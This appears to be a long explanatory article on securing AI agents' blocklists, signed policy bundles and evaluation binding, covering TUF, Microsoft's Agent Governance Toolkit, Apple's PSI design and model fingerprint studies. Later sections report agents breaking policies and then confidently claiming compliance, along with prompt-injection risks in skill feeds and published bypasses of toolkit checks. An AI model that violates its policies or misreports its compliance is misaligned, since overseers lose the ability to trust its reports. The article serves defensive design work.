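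A thief with the right keys could exploit version numbers by publishing a list numbered 1,000,000. Every harness that accepted it would then refuse the genuine version 43 as a rollback. TUF's term for this is a *fast-forward attack*. To recover, the firm replaces the timestamp and snapshot keys, which causes each harness to delete its stored timestamp and snapshot files and start counting versions again.

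### When no fresh list arrives

An intruder who controls the harness's connection can always block downloads. TUF ensures that the harness detects this but leaves the response to whoever builds the application. Anyone who can disrupt the firm's server can shut down the company's purchasing if the purchasing agent stops ordering, or keep a new entry from taking effect if the agent continues with the old list.

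If the breakdown is an accident, a rough calculation seems to favour carrying on. Suppose the agent places 50 orders a day, one order in 10,000 would go to a shop that the firm listed that day, and each such order loses €500. A day without updates then costs 50 × 500 / 10,000, or €2.50 on average, far less than a day without supplies. But if the owner of Phantom Outlet caused the breakdown, the agent is much more likely to come across Phantom Outlet that day. The harness usually can't tell an accident from an attack, so the average is a poor guide to the worst case.

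One middle option is for the company to let the agent reorder from shops it has used before and send every new shop to a manager until a fresh list arrives. This takes some staff time, but an attacker gains much less from blocking the list.

### The Windows driver blocklist

A large blocklist can become outdated even if no attacker interferes with it. A driver is a program that lets an operating system control a piece of hardware, and it runs with very high privileges. Criminals sometimes install a genuine, signed driver with a known flaw to exploit it. Microsoft maintains a blocklist of such drivers. Microsoft (2021) stated that Windows Update automatically delivered new versions of the list to several classes of protected device.

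In 2022 the security researcher Will Dormann found that Windows was not keeping its vulnerable driver blocklist up to date. A fully patched copy of Windows 10 still had driver rules dated December 12, 2019, according to The Stack's *Windows fails to update vulnerable driver blocklist for THREE YEARS*. Microsoft kept updating the list on its website, but the machines didn't download the updates. The effect on those machines was the same as a freeze attack. If the list had carried an expiry date that Windows enforced, the machines would have reported a problem long before Dormann found it.

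Microsoft rewrote its documentation, then released a fix in October 2022. It said the fault was that the list was updated only with full releases of Windows. The fix gave older versions of Windows the same list as Windows 11, where the blocklist was by then on by default. The list still changes mainly with major releases, typically once or twice a year, but the newest version is also available as an optional update.

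Even a machine with the latest update may not block every driver known to be dangerous. Microsoft says the list on its website is usually more complete than the one it delivers, because blocking a driver can stop hardware from working or, in rare cases, crash the computer. INCIBE's vulnerability record *CVE-2022-50238* (2025) treats the difference as a security flaw and rates it 7.4 out of 10. Microsoft replies that it gives most users a smaller list for compatibility and lets experts install the full one. The US version of the record, NVD's *CVE-2022-50238 Detail*, marks the flaw as disputed. A freshness check can't settle this dispute, since a machine can have the latest version of a list that Microsoft has deliberately left incomplete.

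In April 2026 Microsoft moved partly from a blocklist to an *allowlist*, which names what may run and excludes everything else. According to Microsoft's *The Windows Driver Policy*, Windows now loads only drivers that Microsoft has certified, plus some reputable older ones on the allowlist. An outdated blocklist lets in drivers recently found to be dangerous, while an outdated allowlist keeps out new harmless ones. Windows still needs the blocklist because certified drivers can turn out to have flaws.

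Under the new policy, each Windows computer at first only records what it would have blocked. It starts blocking after 250 hours of use and at least three restarts without a violation. Each violation resets the count, so a computer that loads an uncertified old driver every day never reaches the blocking stage.

### A feed of malicious agent skills

Agents now have blocklists of their own. OpenClaw is an open-source agent whose users install skills from a public collection called ClawHub. *ClawdPwned*, a study of malicious skills in that collection, warns that one bad skill could steal credit card numbers or the keys to a cryptocurrency wallet. The security company Prompt Security publishes a feed of known malicious and vulnerable skills and updates it daily. An entry gives the skill's name, the affected versions, the severity and a recommended action, such as immediate removal.

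Whether the agent checks a signature on this feed depends on how the user installs the feed. Prompt Security's full package requires a signed feed by default and compares the signing key with a pinned copy, according to skills.cat's *clawsec-suite*. Users who are still switching over can turn this off with a setting. For the smaller package, Prompt Security's *clawsec-feed* gives commands that verify the software's signed release files, but its example commands for reading the feed download it without checking a signature. ClawHub's *clawsec-feed*, a security review of the smaller package, advises users to prefer the signed installation to the quick download.

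The sample feed includes the date of its last update but no expiry date, so a signed copy from a month ago would still pass a signature check. Prompt Security suggests that the agent save the date of the last feed it saw. A harness could use that date to refuse an older feed, but not to detect a freeze.

Matching can also go wrong when the list is genuine and current. The example command searches for each installed skill's name anywhere in the list of affected skills and ignores the version. The sample entry lists "helper-plus", so a harmless skill called "helper" would trigger a warning, while a copy of helper-plus under an unrelated name would not. Matching by hash would avoid the false alarm, but a malicious author could evade it by changing one byte.

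Snyk's *clawsec-feed* (2026), an audit from May, warns that some feed entries contain text from outside contributors, which could include hidden instructions to the agent. The agent's model reads the feed and acts on it, and a signature on the feed would not stop those instructions.

### Lists whose entries must stay secret

Publishing a blocklist also helps the people it is meant to stop. The owner of Phantom Outlet, for example, can see when the shop is listed and reopen it under a new name. A published list can also embarrass an honest company whose website criminals have taken over. A list kept on its provider's server, like the one for Claude Code, stays secret, but the provider learns which sites the agent tries to visit.

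Secrecy matters most for lists of child sexual abuse images. Online services find copies of known images by comparing hashes with a list from child-protection organisations. If the list were public, offenders could test which images the services would detect. The public can't inspect the images behind the hashes, because possessing them is a crime. Most research on verifying hidden lists deals with this case.

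Hashing alone doesn't hide a list of shops, because shop names are easy to guess. The firm can prevent guessing by *blinding* the hashes with a secret number. Suppose its secret number is 5. It raises each hash to the power of 5, divides by 467 and publishes the remainder. Bogus Bargains, with the hash 135, becomes 293. Phantom Outlet, with the hash 180, becomes 195. With numbers of realistic size, nobody without the secret can work back from the published numbers or test guesses against them.

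### Apple's published root hash

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would compare photos with a blinded list of known abuse images before uploading them to iCloud, its online storage service. *The Apple PSI System* (Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues, 2021) describes the cryptography. For each photo, the phone encrypts a short message with a key that it derives from the photo's hash and a blinded entry. Apple's server can work out the key only if the photo matches the entry. Even then, Apple learns only that there was a match, until the number of matches passes a threshold, which it planned to set at about 30. The phone also sends some fake matches, so that Apple can't count the real ones below the threshold. The system never reveals to the phone whether a photo matched.

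Bhowmick and colleagues required Apple to send the same blinded list to every phone in the world as part of an operating system update. Apple promised to publish a root hash of the list for each version of the system, so that users could compare it with the one on their phones. A match would have shown that a phone had the published list and not one made specially for its owner, but it would not have revealed what was on the list.

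Apple also promised to include only images that at least two child-protection organisations in different countries had submitted. The root hash could not prove this. The design did allow a trusted third party who knew both the original hashes and the blinded list to certify that the list was derived from those hashes, but everyone else would have had to rely on that party.

Critics, including several well-known cryptographers, warned that a government could force Apple to add political images to the list. Apple postponed the system in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. It therefore never had to show how the promise would work in practice, and nobody knows how many users would have compared the hashes.

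### Proofs about a hidden list

*Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) responded to this criticism with three kinds of proof that the public could check. The first shows that outside groups have approved the hidden list. The second shows that a particular lawful image is not on it. The third ensures that users eventually learn when the system has wrongly matched their content. Kulshrestha and Mayer had built a similar matching system before Apple's announcement and had publicly warned that it was dangerous, so they were not defending Apple's plan.

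The toy blocklist can illustrate the second kind. An honest shop called Plain Paper, with the hash 108, wants to know that it isn't on the hidden list. The firm raises 108 to the power of 5, divides by 467 and announces the remainder, 459. That number is not on the blinded list, which contains only 293 and 195. But the shop needs to know that the firm really used its secret number, 5, and not some other number. Suppose the firm published 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32, along with the list. The two sides can then proceed as follows, always dividing by 467 and keeping the remainder:

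1. The firm picks a random number, 7, and sends the shop 2<sup>7</sup> and 108<sup>7</sup>, which come to 128 and 88.
2. The shop picks a random challenge, 3.
3. The firm answers with 7 + 3 × 5, which is 22.
4. The shop checks that 2<sup>22</sup> equals 128 × 32<sup>3</sup>. Both come to 177.
5. The shop checks that 108<sup>22</sup> equals 88 × 459<sup>3</sup>. Both come to 243.

If the firm had used a different number to produce 459, it could pass both checks only by guessing the challenge in advance. The shop can't work out the 5 from the answer because it doesn't know the 7. Cryptographers call this a *zero-knowledge proof* because it shows a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. A complete system must also prove that the firm used the same secret number for the list.

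A proof of absence covers only the items that somebody asks about. Approval by outside groups reduces the power of a single provider, but the groups could make the same mistake or come under pressure from the same government. Scheffler and her co-authors acknowledge that technology alone can't settle whether to trust the list.

### A lookup that only the user's device can read

In Apple's design, the company learns about matches and the user doesn't. Thomas, Meiklejohn and colleagues (2023), in *Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting*, reverse this. Their two protocols, from a team at Google, let a device check an item without revealing the item or the result to the list's operator. If the purchasing agent's company used the faster one, the harness would look up Phantom Outlet like this:

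1. The harness picks a random number, 3. It raises 180 to the power of 3, divides by 467 and sends the firm the remainder, 104.
2. The firm raises 104 to the power of its secret number, 5, and returns the remainder, 316.
3. The harness undoes its own step by raising 316 to the power of 311, which reverses the effect of the 3. It gets 195.
4. The harness finds 195 on the blinded list and refuses the order.

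The firm sees only 104 and can't tell which shop it stands for without the 3. The harness gets information about only that shop. It could still get the whole list by querying every shop, so the firm has to limit the number of queries.

Thomas and colleagues add three guarantees. First, every entry carries signatures from the *curators*, the organisations that judged the item harmful. These signatures are encrypted with the item's blinded number as the key. The published list contains a further hash of that number, not the number itself, so only a device that looks up the item can read the signatures. Second, the operator enters a hash of the whole list in a transparency log, and the device checks that it has the logged version. Third, auditors with special access can reconstruct the list and examine the items behind it.

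They say that Apple's design offers none of these proofs. That seems harsh on the second point, because a user could have compared root hashes, though their protocol makes the device do the comparison.

The faster protocol requires modest storage and computation. An entry with one curator's signature takes 98 bytes, so a million entries take about 98 megabytes. Each additional signature adds 64 bytes per entry, so three curators' signatures would bring the total to about 226 megabytes. On a Pixel 6 Pro phone, the computation for one lookup takes less than 0.2 milliseconds, so most of the delay comes from the network.

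In the second protocol, the list stays on the server, so the device has no stored copy that could go out of date. The device fetches one encrypted section of the list using *homomorphic encryption*, which lets a server compute on data it can't read. For about 870,000 entries, each lookup takes the server 1.4 seconds of computing, about 18,000 times as long as in the faster protocol. An attacker could easily overload such a server with requests.

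The faster protocol leaves a copy on the device, so old entries need a way to expire. Curators can change their keys regularly or sign a date with each hash. Either would stop an operator from reusing an entry that a curator has withdrawn. Thomas and colleagues expect coordinating the dates among many curators to be difficult.

The device also treats an item as harmless if the curator's signature on its entry is invalid. This protects people from censorship by forged entries, which is a sensible priority for private messages. It would be risky for the purchasing agent, because an operator could unblock Phantom Outlet by publishing its entry with a broken signature.

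### Wrong and missing entries

These proofs can show where an entry came from, who approved it and whether everyone has the same list, but not whether the entry belongs there. In December 2008 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that keeps a confidential list of web pages with illegal images of children, added a Wikipedia article because of the album cover it showed. The foundation removed the article four days later after considering how long and how widely the image had been available, though it still thought the image might be illegal. The same organisation made both decisions about the same image, so a signature, a log entry and a proof of approval could all have been valid each time.

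If a user thinks an item was wrongly blocked, the protocols from Thomas and colleagues let them take the item and the curators' signatures to a journalist or a court, and the curators can't deny having listed it. Doing so reveals that the user had the item, which is a serious deterrent if it is an image that may be illegal but hardly matters if it is the name of a shop. An auditor with special access can look for wrong entries without involving users, but a person still has to judge whether an item is harmful.

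Missing entries are harder to detect. The operator may choose which of the curators' entries to use, and the device has no record of the ones the operator left out. A curator could look up its own entries to see whether the operator included them. But nobody can check a blocklist against every fraudulent shop, because nobody has a complete list of them. Until noon on Tuesday, the security firm's latest blocklist did not include Phantom Outlet, yet it would have passed every freshness test.

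## Signed policy files for agents

A day-old blocklist might lose the purchasing agent's company an order or two. A false policy file could do far more damage, because it sets the agent's spending limits. Large companies also now want to write one set of rules and send it to all their agents, and outside specialists have started writing rules for others to use, such as rules for handling medical records. Microsoft gives both trends as reasons for *ADR 0029*, its May 2026 proposal for signing policy files.

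The proposal would change the Agent Governance Toolkit, Microsoft's open-source software for checking an agent's actions against a policy. The toolkit currently loads any well-formed policy file unchecked, even one that somebody altered during download. When Microsoft (2026) launched the toolkit on April 2, it included signature checks for plugins but not for policies.

### Still a proposal

In June 2026, Microsoft's *Architecture Decision Records* listed the signing design as "proposed", meaning under review, rather than "accepted", meaning implemented. The label isn't always reliable, since Microsoft had released code in May for another decision still listed as proposed. But the release notes also suggest that the signing design hadn't been implemented. Microsoft's *Releases* mentions it only as documentation, in version 4.0.0 on June 1. The notes for version 4.1.0, released eight days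 later, list new signature checks for registering an agent but none for loading a policy.

An early version of the next policy layer, AGT 5.0, denies an action when its own checks fail. It also keeps the working copy of the rules outside the agent's working folder, so the agent can't overwrite them before they take effect. Its description doesn't mention signatures on policies. *Agent Governance Toolkit*, a September review by the consultancy Rubinlake, lists 4.1.0 as the newest version and cites no company that uses the toolkit in production. The signing design had therefore probably not been implemented by then.

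### From bundle to loaded policy

Under the proposal, a publisher packs its policy files into a *bundle*, an archive with a manifest that names the publisher and the version and gives the hash of every file. Suppose the company's security team publishes its spending policy, whose toy hash is 388, as version 4. The manifest reads "version 4, policy 388" and has the hash 574. The team signs this hash with its private key, 411, and gets 344. The real design uses SHA-256 and Ed25519, an elliptic-curve signature scheme. The harness then works through these checks:

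1. It reads the bundle into memory, refuses it if any file is missing or unlisted, and hashes the manifest to get 574.
2. It looks up the publisher in the company's *trust file*, which lists the publishers that the company accepts and the fingerprints of their keys. It raises 344 to the power of 3, divides by 667 and gets a remainder of 574, so the signature fits.
3. It hashes the policy and gets 388, which matches the manifest.
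4. It reads the rules, works out what kinds of things they control, and compares these with what the trust file lets this publisher control.
5. It compares the version, 4, with the minimum in the trust file, and refuses any bundle more than a year old.
6. It checks that a transparency log contains the bundle's hash and no notice withdrawing it.
7. It compares the bundle's hash with the one in the company's lockfile.
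8. It repeats these checks for any other bundle that this one depends on, then merges the rules.
9. It writes an audit record with the bundle's hash, the key and the log position, so that an auditor can later tell which rules the agent had loaded.

If any check fails, the harness loads nothing from the bundle.

The trust file has to list the fingerprints because a publisher may offer its current keys on its own website. An intruder who took over the website could post a new key, but the harness would refuse it because its fingerprint would not be in the trust file.

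Each manifest also has a label on which the author declares what the rules affect, such as spending, network access or content filters. Microsoft treats this label as advice for human readers. An author could label a bundle a content filter and include a rule about spending, so the harness determines what the rules affect by reading the rules themselves, and refuses any section it doesn't recognise. In Microsoft's sample trust file, one outside publisher may add permissions and content filters but may not change prohibitions or spending controls. The check covers only the kind of rule, so a publisher that may set spending limits can raise the limit from €500 to €50,000 and still pass.

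The minimum version and the lockfile both guard against rollback. If the minimum is 3, an intruder's copy of version 3 passes that check but fails the lockfile check, because the lockfile holds the exact hash of version 4. Since the lockfile pins one version, someone has to install version 5 and record its hash before an agent will load it. This suits a spending policy that changes a few times a month better than a blocklist.

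The lockfile also limits what a thief can do with the publisher's key. Microsoft wants the log, or the program that installs bundles, to reject a second bundle with the same name and version but different content, so the thief can't quietly replace version 4. The thief can still publish a false version 5, but no agent loads it until somebody at the company installs it.

### When policies conflict

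Suppose the company loads two bundles. The security team's bundle forbids orders above €500 without approval, and the catering department's bundle allows any order from its usual supplier. An order for €800 from that supplier matches both rules. In Microsoft's design, the harness collects the prohibitions from every bundle before it checks any permissions, so the order waits for approval. No bundle can remove, narrow or outrank a prohibition in another.

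This protects the company only from actions that somebody has thought to forbid. If an outside bundle allows the agent to buy gift cards and no bundle forbids it, the agent may buy them. Mistaken prohibitions are also hard to undo. If the catering bundle accidentally forbids all orders on Fridays, no other bundle can correct it, so the catering department has to publish a new version.

### Withdrawing a policy

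A publisher can withdraw a bundle by posting a notice in the transparency log, signed with a key that is still trusted or with a recovery key. The company can also block a bundle without the publisher by adding the bundle's hash to its own trust file. If a key is stolen, adding its fingerprint to that file blocks everything signed with the key.

A publisher's notice may arrive late. The lockfile stores the log's signed tree head and an inclusion proof from the day of installation, so that agents can start quickly or without an internet connection. These show that the bundle entered the log but can't reveal a notice posted afterwards. Microsoft asks the harness to confirm that no such notice exists, but also promises that routine loads need no network call. The harness can't rule out a recent notice without one. The company using the bundle would find out when it next contacted the log, for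 instance when its developers rebuilt the application.

Notices are also permanent. A thief with the publisher's key could revoke the genuine policy, and every harness that saw the notice would reject the policy until the publisher issued a new version.

A harness that loads nothing after a failed check may leave the agent without a policy. Microsoft has already accepted a separate rule that errors in evaluating a policy lead to a refusal, so such an agent should stop instead of acting freely. A mistaken notice could then halt purchasing across the company. Some projects avoid this risk, at least for a time. The software around car-bundle, a library for signing agents' files, warns about a bad signature but still loads the file, so that existing setups keep working while their operators begin to sign. Forged files will also load until that period ends.

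### The unsigned trust file

All these checks depend on the trust file. It determines whose keys are accepted, what each publisher may control, how old a version may be and which keys the company has revoked. It is the root of trust, and it has no signature. Microsoft assumes that the platform protects it, for example through file permissions or a read-only system image. The harness records the file's hash and date each time it starts, so comparing these records can reveal a change.

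If an intruder can write to the trust file as well as the policy folder, the new checks add little, because the intruder can approve a publisher of their own. The design is still an improvement, since one small file that rarely changes is easier to guard than a folder of policies. Microsoft plans to add a signature to the trust file. The harness would then need a key to check that signature, and something would have to protect that key.

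The toolkit's existing command for loading a built-in template by name would also keep working without these checks. A company that wanted only signed policies would have to make sure its agents didn't use that command.

Operators would have the extra work of maintaining both the trust file and the lockfile. The trust file starts empty, so a new user's first bundle won't load until the user approves its publisher. Whenever the toolkit gains a new kind of rule, its developers have to update the harness to classify it. Microsoft also advises companies to repeat the checks on a schedule, because someone could edit a loaded rule on a running machine.

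Rubinlake points out that even without signatures, changing a policy in the toolkit means editing YAML, running tests and deploying the result. Lawyers and compliance staff therefore depend on engineers for every change. Rubinlake expects most teams to find deciding who owns the policy files harder than the software itself.

### Who should approve a set of rules?

The toolkit already includes templates named after laws such as HIPAA, the US health privacy act. Microsoft leaves open whether the project should sign and publish an approved set of these templates. Someone would have to choose which laws to cover, how strictly to review each policy and who keeps the signing key. Microsoft calls these questions of governance, not architecture, and wants to settle them with the community.

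Open Policy Agent's *AGT Policies Africa* describes ready-made rules for AI agents in nine African jurisdictions, covering laws such as Kenya's Data Protection Act and Nigeria's limits on bank transfers. A Kenyan bank could use a signature to check that the rules came from the expected author, but not that the author had understood the Data Protection Act.

Requiring a second signer might help. *Agent-to-Agent Trust, Identity, and Verifiable Provenance* (Trujillo, 2026), an individual proposal to the IETF, requires two signatures on agents' changing policies. If one signer were a lawyer, the bank would at least know that a lawyer had approved the text, though the lawyer could still be wrong.

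### Simpler designs

Open Policy Agent, an open-source engine that companies already use to decide what their software may do, offers a simpler kind of signed bundle. The bundle contains a signed list of file hashes, which the engine verifies with a key the operator set up separately. Operators have to turn this check on. If it fails, the engine reports the failure and keeps its current rules, so the agent stays under rules that somebody once approved. But an intruder who corrupts every new bundle can keep the agent under those old rules indefinitely, and the company notices only if someone reads the reports.

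Microsoft's *OpenAPM v0.1*, a format for packages that agents install, checks a package's hashes before unpacking it but leaves verifying the publisher's identity to the next version.

agentkernel, which runs coding agents inside small virtual machines, signs the text of a policy together with its version number and expiry date. Because the signature covers the version, nobody can pass off version 4 as version 7. The program rejects a bundle if it has expired, comes from an unknown key or falls below a minimum version. However, the expiry date and the minimum version are both optional. If a company uses neither, an old policy loads for as long as its key remains valid. The code also makes no use of a transparency log, so a dishonest policy server that held the signing key could send different rules to different machines. Signed policies are available only in agentkernel's "enterprise" build.

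LocalGPT, an assistant that runs on the user's own computer, protects its policy file with a *message authentication code* instead of a digital signature. When the user approves a policy, LocalGPT computes the code from the file and a secret key stored on the device. At the start of each session, it computes the code again with the same key. If the two codes differ, the file has changed since the user approved it. The user may have edited it and forgotten to approve the new version, or the assistant may have changed it by following malicious instructions hidden in something it read.

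The same secret key both makes and checks the code, so an auditor needs the key to check a policy and could then use it to forge one. This hardly matters to one person protecting one file on one machine, as long as no malicious program can read the key. But the firm that sells the second agent could not use such a code to prove anything to the purchasing agent.

If the check fails, LocalGPT ignores the user's policy and continues with a few built-in rules. Its developers write that the system "never fails open", but that is true only if the built-in rules are at least as strict as the user's. A user who had forbidden the assistant to open a certain folder would lose that protection. If the policy file disappears, LocalGPT treats this as normal for a new workspace.

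LocalGPT also cuts the text of a valid policy after 4,096 characters, so a rule at the end of a long file may never reach the model. It rejects the whole file if it finds a phrase typical of an attack, such as an instruction to ignore earlier instructions, so it might reject a policy that quotes the phrase as a warning. LocalGPT then puts the remaining text into the model's prompt, but the message authentication code doesn't affect whether the model follows the policy.

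### Verified is not the same as obeyed

Claude Code's harness enforces its settings, but the model may not follow the instructions in CLAUDE.md. A signed policy has the same weakness if the harness only puts it in the prompt. Microsoft says rules in a prompt "aren't enforceable", because the model reads them in the same stream as web pages, tool results and possibly an attacker's text.

For this reason, the toolkit's next version adopts a design that checks the agent at eight points, including just before each tool call. In Microsoft's example, an email agent may not write to anyone outside the company. Code reads the recipient's address and denies the call if the address is external, so enforcement doesn't depend on the model. Under Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, the policy engine only returns a verdict, and the program running the agent has to carry it out.

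*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls reliance on the prompt "Pretty Please" enforcement and recommends enforcing rules in code wherever possible. Tests in *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) support this advice. They placed an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 in situations designed to produce violations. Without the policy in its prompt, the agent made a forbidden call in over 98 per cent of them, as expected, since it had not seen the rules. With the policy, it still did so in 13 to 15 per cent. Three other models, used as outside guards, let through 10 to 17 per cent of the violations, and a guard trained for the task let through about 8 per cent. A valid signature on the policy would not have prevented any of these violations. The percentages are not failure rates for everyday work.

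Coding agents often read their instructions from a file called AGENTS.md. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) cites an earlier evaluation in which agents followed individual policies about 80 to 86 per cent of the time. At those rates, an agent given five policies would follow all of them in only 32 to 46 per cent of tasks, assuming its lapses were independent. The paper also cites an evaluation in which four models never followed rules that required them to reject a contribution, even when the prompt included the exact text of the rules.

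The study tested one policy, written in four styles, in the instruction files of 86 tasks. The effect of style differed across four combinations of harness and model. A company that found an effective wording would therefore have to retest it after any change to the harness or model.

Agents sometimes do much better. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested a customer-service agent that had to offer a credit before it paid a refund. The rule held in 26 to 30 of 30 trials, depending on how the agent received its tools and instructions. Even 30 successes in 30 trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10 per cent, so a company whose agent handled a thousand refunds a month could not rely on that result.

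Asking the agent whether it complied doesn't help much. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026) tested agents that had to follow a long handbook while they worked. Agents frequently ran the check that a rule required and then acted against its result. In nearly every failed run, the agent ended by confidently stating that it had followed the handbook, often citing the sections it had broken. The study supports turning policies into code that checks each tool call.

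Code can enforce a rule only if it has the facts the rule depends on. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, tested five leading models on tasks where the models could not see the facts needed to apply a policy. They describe agents taking actions that looked valid and had the user's approval but broke the policy. A separate checker that could consult the organisation's records reached 93 per cent accuracy. Similarly, the purchasing agent's harness could not enforce a rule against ordering from suppliers under investigation without a list of those suppliers.

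Code can also miss violations if it checks in the wrong place. *ActPlane* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks test enforcement at the tool call but not when an agent causes the same effect indirectly, for instance through another program it starts. Rubinlake notes that Microsoft's toolkit does not connect actions that are harmless on their own but leak data together, such as reading a database and then sending a message. Outside testers have also published 15 ways around the toolkit's checks. Some rules, such as "prefer reliable suppliers", require judgement and are hard to write as code.

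A small tool called chock deals with this by labeling each policy as enforced, enforced only when a developer commits code, or advisory. In the purchasing agent's policy, the €500 limit could be enforced and the preference for reliable suppliers would be advisory, although one signature covers both. The company can assign these labels for its own harness because it can inspect the code, but for the second agent it would have to rely on the seller's labels.

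## Checking that a model card or test result describes the system in use

Suppose this time that the seller's report is honest. In March the second agent filled in 91 of 100 customs forms correctly, and the seller signed the result and entered it in a public log. In April the seller moved the agent to a cheaper language model without changing the agent's name. When the purchasing agent reads the report in May, the file is unchanged, the signature is valid and the auditor has seen the same version, but the score comes from a system that is no longer in use.

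The missing property is *binding*, a checkable link between a statement and the exact system it describes. (A binding commitment, by contrast, ties an author to a text.) *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) defines a safety claim as bound if its identifier for the system, such as a model name or a hash, leads to the tested configuration every time, for everyone meant to rely on the claim. Binding therefore depends on the period and the users considered. For example, a Git branch name may point to the same code for an afternoon, while a commit hash always does.

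An unbound claim can still be true of the system somebody tested, but nobody can tell which system that was. If the auditor repeats the customs test in May and gets 70, the auditor can't tell from the agent's name alone whether the original score was wrong, the auditor ran the test differently, or the seller changed the agent.

### More than the weights

For a file that people download, binding is simple. The test report gives the file's hash, and anyone who has the file can compare. A customer of a hosted system never holds the files, and there is more to identify than the model's weights. Ristea and Mavroudis also count:

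- the system prompt, which is the provider's standing instructions to the model
- the documents the model can look up and the tools it can use
- the filters that block harmful requests and answers
- the settings that control how the model picks its words
- the serving software, the hardware and the rules that send each request to a server

A provider can change any of these and keep the name, without being dishonest. In 2025, the version of xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X ran with an altered system prompt three times. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third. The same name can also refer to several configurations at once, for instance while a provider tests an update on some of its users.

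### Names that outlived their systems

In April 2025, users of ChatGPT noticed that the model GPT-4o had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI traced the problem to a training update that gave too much weight to users' short-term approval, and reversed the update within four days. The model was called GPT-4o throughout. Researchers who had tested it a few days earlier could not tell whether their results still applied.

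The same month, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a high score on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. An experimental version tuned for conversation had earned the score, not the model that people could download. Meta's announcement called the version experimental, but LMArena later said that Meta should have made the difference clearer. Unlike GPT-4o, which changed after it was tested, the tested and released versions of Maverick were different from the start.

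Some providers routinely reuse model names. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's name "deepseek-chat" pointed to ten documented releases over nineteen months. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that on January 29, 2026, the hosting company Together AI began sending requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. Both companies announced these changes, but a harness that compared only names would have missed them.

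Hosts can also serve the same model differently. Microsoft's Azure adds content filters by default that OpenAI's own service doesn't have, so a safety score from one may not hold for the other. Together AI discloses the numerical precision at which it runs OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, but Groq, which also hosts the model, does not.

Abraham and Bucknall examined nine AI developers and found none that offered outsiders a way to connect a hosted model's answer to the evaluation of the system that produced it. The developers test their models, and seven publish safety scores. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, for example, gives scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but customers request dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The card doesn't specify which dated version was tested.

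Anthropic came closest, stating in its card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it ran the evaluations on the final released version. However, some scores for dangerous abilities are the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. This is a cautious way to estimate risk, but it doesn't measure the model customers use. Abraham and Bucknall relied on public documents and ordinary access, so they could not have seen any private arrangements with auditors.

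The hosting company Replicate identifies each deployed model by a hash of its content and keeps old versions available. A customer who only sends requests receives answers, not files, and so has to trust Replicate that the hash belongs to the model that is running. The claim that an evaluator who records the hash can later verify that the served model is identical therefore goes too far for such a customer.

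### 223 fingerprints for one model name

One of OpenAI's programming interfaces returns a short code called system_fingerprint with each answer, which is a more detailed identifier than a model name. OpenAI said the code identifies the configuration that served the request, and advised developers to treat a new code as a sign of a change.

Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether this code could tie a claim to the system in use. Between March 11 and May 10, 2026, they collected 69,600 responses, 11,600 for each of six model names. They always sent the same prompt from the same account and turned off random variation as far as OpenAI allows.

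| Model name | Distinct fingerprints | Share of the commonest |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 37 | 18.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 77 | 14.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4.1 | 223 | 7.2% |

Four of the names include a date, which is supposed to fix the version. Even for the most consistent of these, two responses picked at random would have the same fingerprint less than 19 per cent of the time, because the chance of a match can't exceed the share of responses with the most common fingerprint. If an auditor recorded the fingerprint during a test and a customer checked it a month later, the two would usually differ.

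Someone who had collected all the codes could use them to tell some versions apart. The May and November 2024 versions shared no codes with any other name. The name "gpt-4o" shared 121 codes with the August 2024 version, which fits OpenAI's statement that the short name pointed to that version.

However, a fingerprint can change without the system's behaviour changing. OpenAI has never published exactly what the fingerprint covers, and it may change when a request reaches a different but equivalent server. Ristea and Mavroudis call a name unstable only if it leads to *materially* different configurations, but they counted fingerprints and didn't compare the answers. Their study therefore doesn't prove that these names are unstable by their own definition.

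Earlier measurements give the objection some support. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 *endpoints*, the addresses at which providers offer models. Every hour they sent the letter "x" to each endpoint and recorded the probabilities of the possible first words of the answer. Over more than four months they found 37 suspected changes, but none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. One of OpenAI's endpoints served the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which later showed 129 fingerprints.

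This evidence is also limited, because the monitoring took place in 2025, before the fingerprint study, and raised an alarm only when a difference rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. If a service constantly switched between slightly different configurations, the switching would become part of that average and go unnoticed. Serving software can also affect the words a model produces. In *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026), a classifier identified the serving software perfectly from a model's answers when random variation was turned off.

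The study therefore shows that OpenAI's code can't bind a test result to a system, but not that GPT-4.1 behaved in 223 different ways. Customers may soon lose even this code, since OpenAI has marked it as deprecated and left it out of its newer interface.

### Compressed copies of open models

Binding should be easier for open-weight models, since anyone can download and hash them. But people who run them on their own computers typically use quantized copies, which are smaller because they store each weight less precisely. For example, a program can compress the weights 0.52, 1.47 and 2.04 by storing each as the nearest whole number of 0.5 steps, which gives the codes 1, 3 and 4. When the model runs, these codes stand for 0.5, 1.5 and 2.0.

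The developer signs the original weights, but the compressed copy usually comes from somebody else, who can sign it too. That second signature shows who published the copy but doesn't prove that it was made from the developer's weights. It would be just as valid if the publisher had put different values in the file. The developer's signature doesn't help either, because it covers a file with a different hash.

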